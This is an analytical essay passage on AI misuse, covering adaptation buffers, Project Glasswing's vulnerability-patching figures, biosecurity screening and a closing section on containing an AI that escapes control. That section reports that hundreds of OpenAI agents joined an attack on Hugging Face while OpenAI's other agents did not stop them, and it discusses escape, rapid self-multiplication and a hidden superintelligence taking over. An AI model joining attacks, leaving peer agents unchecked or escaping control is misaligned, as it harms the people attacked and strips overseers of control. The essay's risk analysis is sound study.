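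Adaptation can reduce the harm from attacks in three ways. Avoidance makes attempts less likely, defence makes them less likely to succeed, and remedies reduce the damage from successful attacks. The effects multiply, so halving the number of attempts, their success rate and the damage from each successful attack would cut total harm by seven-eighths. That would offset an eightfold rise in attempts after somebody published a dangerous model.

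All this takes time, and the lag between developers provides some. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called this time an "adaptation buffer". She counts it from when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability to when the ability is widely available. Her strategy works only if defenders can prepare within that time. For example, if testers see an ability coming three months before any model has it, and open-weight models match the first one five months later, defenders have eight months, which is too short for a defence that takes two years.

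Toner prefers this to trying to stop dangerous models from spreading permanently. Building a model with a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so a permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller projects. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She does favour delaying open releases to allow more time to prepare. She also admits that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

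### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing is the first large test of this idea. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million of free use of its Mythos Preview model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw.

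The number of Glasswing partners grew to about 200 in June, according to The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported in October that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* says that the figures came from only 33 organisations and that just over 9,300 patches have been made so far, equal to about 7% of the flaws. The true share is probably higher, since fewer than half of the surveyed partners said how many flaws they had patched, as Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

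The figures for open-source software are more detailed, because Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard. These were the totals on 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

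Maintainers had patched 629, or about 12%, of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. If they released all of those patches in the seven months after Glasswing began, they averaged about 90 a month, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 reports would take about four years. This estimate is pessimistic because many reports were recent, some patches go unrecorded, and some reports are presumably wrong, since most went to maintainers without an outside review.

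A harsher analysis by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), notes that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 of all 37,966 findings as fixed, and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is stronger, since the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner and confirmed only six, all as low severity. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

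Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people to check, report and fix the flaws. In May, Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Organisations that fix their own code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and business customers used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

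Anthropic has since moved some of its support from finding flaws to fixing them, as it explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing*. In August it set up a $35 million fund to help open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund gives them Claude credits, which help if a model can write the patch, but a maintainer still has to check it.

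A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Linux developers fixed one serious flaw in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October. Companies that run old versions of a program may need someone to rewrite the patch for those versions. IBM and Red Hat, which say they fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java software, described this rewriting as the real work, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026).

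In the long run, better tools for both sides may favour defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any one of them. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with about 100p(1 − p) flaws to use. That's 9 flaws when p is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and 5 when it is 95%. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) describes this pattern, in which attackers gain first and defenders later. But defenders gain only if they fix enough of what they find. If they fix only 12% of it, attackers have about 84 flaws to use when p is 95%.

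So far, well-staffed companies that control their own software have had enough time in the buffer, but it has been too short for much of the open-source code they rely on. It was also shorter than Anthropic expected. When the company expanded Glasswing in June, it thought similar models could become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later.

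Open-weight models can also help defenders. When closed models blocked Hugging Face's staff from analysing the July attack, they used an open-weight model instead. Security teams can now apply to Anthropic for less restricted models, and Todd reports that the company aims to answer requests for the most basic tier within a few days. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so an organisation that hasn't already applied would be wise to keep an open-weight model ready.

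### Why biology is harder

Chinese scientists released the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost 11 months later. After another year, nearly half of the world's people still hadn't had a dose. Governments and vaccine makers have since set a target of developing a vaccine against a new disease within 100 days. Even that could be too slow, because if infections doubled every week, 100 cases would become 1.6 million in 14 weeks.

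Defences against an engineered disease therefore have to be in place before anyone knows what the disease will be. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, better monitoring for outbreaks, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. Most of these would take years to put in place, while AI developers trail one another by months.

At least one biological defence runs on software. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign toxins so that their genes no longer resembled known ones, and many of the new sequences got past the screening. After their makers updated them, the screening tools caught about 97% of the sequences most likely to work. But screening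 can stop only people who order from a company that screens.

Containing the harm is more urgent the more AI helps people without training. The best evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For eight weeks, 153 novices tried laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it.

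The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. Tests of planning on paper give more worrying results. In a 2025 Anthropic test, people who used Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet.

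These results suggest that in 2025 the main obstacle for a novice was laboratory skill, which a chatbot couldn't supply. But the trial was too small to rule out a significant benefit from the chatbot, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable. Very few people would need to succeed. The trial is also weak evidence about what a chatbot could do for a trained biologist who lacks only one or two pieces of knowledge.

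### What attackers have done so far

The documented harm is much smaller than tests of AI ability might suggest. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. According to Todd, they are known to have used 14 of the 1,061 flaws discovered with any AI in the first half of 2026, which is about the usual rate for flaws in general. Attackers choose a flaw because it gets them into something valuable, and using a stolen password is often easier than exploiting a flaw.

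But those counts mostly cover flaws that defenders found and made public. A flaw that a criminal finds with a model enters the counts only after somebody detects the attack, and investigators may never learn that AI was involved. The figures for the first half of the year also predate GLM-5.3.

Most of the detailed cases involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of more than $500,000. That November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, a few of which succeeded.

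Anthropic knew about these attacks because they ran on its servers. Nobody keeps a similar record for private copies of an open-weight model, so the attacks don't show that criminals prefer closed models. One of the few traces of attackers using an open-weight model came from Ukraine, whose computer emergency team reported in July 2025 that malware was using Alibaba's Qwen model to generate commands to run on infected computers. The team tentatively linked the malware to Russian military hackers. Even this malware used a copy on somebody else's server, and the host could have cut off access.

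The clearest harm from open-weight models is fake sexual imagery of children and adults, which Bernardi and colleagues were already citing in 2024.

Terrorists and other violent attackers have used chatbots as well. The soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had used an AI chat program for similar research. Each attack killed only the attacker. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given the Las Vegas bomber information already available on the internet, along with warnings. It's hard to know whether either man could have carried out his attack without AI.

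There is even less evidence about biological weapons. The accounts that Anthropic banned in 2026 show that people have asked for help with work that could support such weapons, but they don't show that anyone built one. This is reassuring about the present, though a record of small attacks is a poor basis for estimating the chance of a rare and very large one.

### What if there is no defence?

Adaptation requires a workable defence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if someone invented a weapon with no defence against it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, physics might have allowed anyone to cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of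 metal between two sheets of glass.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing it. Today, governments can't reliably stop people from secretly preparing an attack, countries can't reliably cooperate on global problems, and a few of the world's billions of people want to cause mass destruction. If one person in ten million would use a weapon of mass destruction, and a million people could, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them would. If 100 million people could, it is nearly certain that at least one would.

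Bostrom's possible remedies include stronger global government and surveillance capable of stopping almost any individual before they cause a catastrophe. He describes a device with cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear. He accepts that a tyrant could misuse these powers, but thinks they might be worth having if some possible technology would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it.

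In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for another approach, which is to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as air filtration, rapid vaccines and software that can be mathematically proved correct. These protect people without requiring them to trust a central authority. Past experience also suggests that controlling a technology is hard. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

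Buterin's approach seems better for the dangers people can already see. Clean air and secure software are useful even if no attack comes, while universal surveillance would certainly do harm to guard against a weapon that may not exist. But this doesn't refute Bostrom. The order in which technologies are invented still matters, because a defence that takes ten years to build has to be started long before the weapon appears, and some weapons may have no defence.

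### Can safeguarded AI contain an AI that has escaped control?

Toner doesn't extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control. People have a lot of experience with criminals who get better tools, but none with opponents more capable than themselves. One hope is that other AI systems would contain the escaped ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, examined an assumption behind this hope in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that if AI systems that do what people want control 99% of the world's computing power, they can copy any good strategy that an uncontrolled AI uses with the other 1%, so people should keep about 99% of the influence. Christiano also lists ways this could fail. For example, an uncontrolled AI could threaten to release a disease that would harm people but not AI systems.

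A head start in resources also matters less if the uncontrolled AI grows quickly. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of the defenders' computing power. If that fraction doubles every week, the AI catches up in ten weeks, and if it doubles every day, in ten days. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. Those agents weren't trying to multiply, and OpenAI could shut them down because they ran on its computers.

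Daily doubling is probably unrealistic for today's models. A full copy of GLM-5.3 needs eight high-end chips, which most hacked computers don't have, and the owners of large data centres tend to notice when someone else is using them. A smaller or more efficient model would face fewer of these obstacles. Yudkowsky rejects this way of thinking about the contest because he expects a superintelligent AI to stay hidden until it can kill everyone at once. If he is right, the defenders would never get to use their resources.

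The defending systems also have handicaps, since they have to obey the law and wait for people to approve risky actions. Their safeguards may hinder their work, as Hugging Face's staff discovered. They may also fail to act against an AI that shares their flaws. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's other agents did not stop them. Defenders could reduce this risk by using models from several developers.

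Whether the harm can be contained depends largely on where the uncontrolled AI comes from. Leading developers will usually have a more capable model than a downloaded open-weight copy, and far more chips to run it on. But the newest model inside a leading company may be more capable than anything the defenders have, and they would need to catch it before it left the company's servers.
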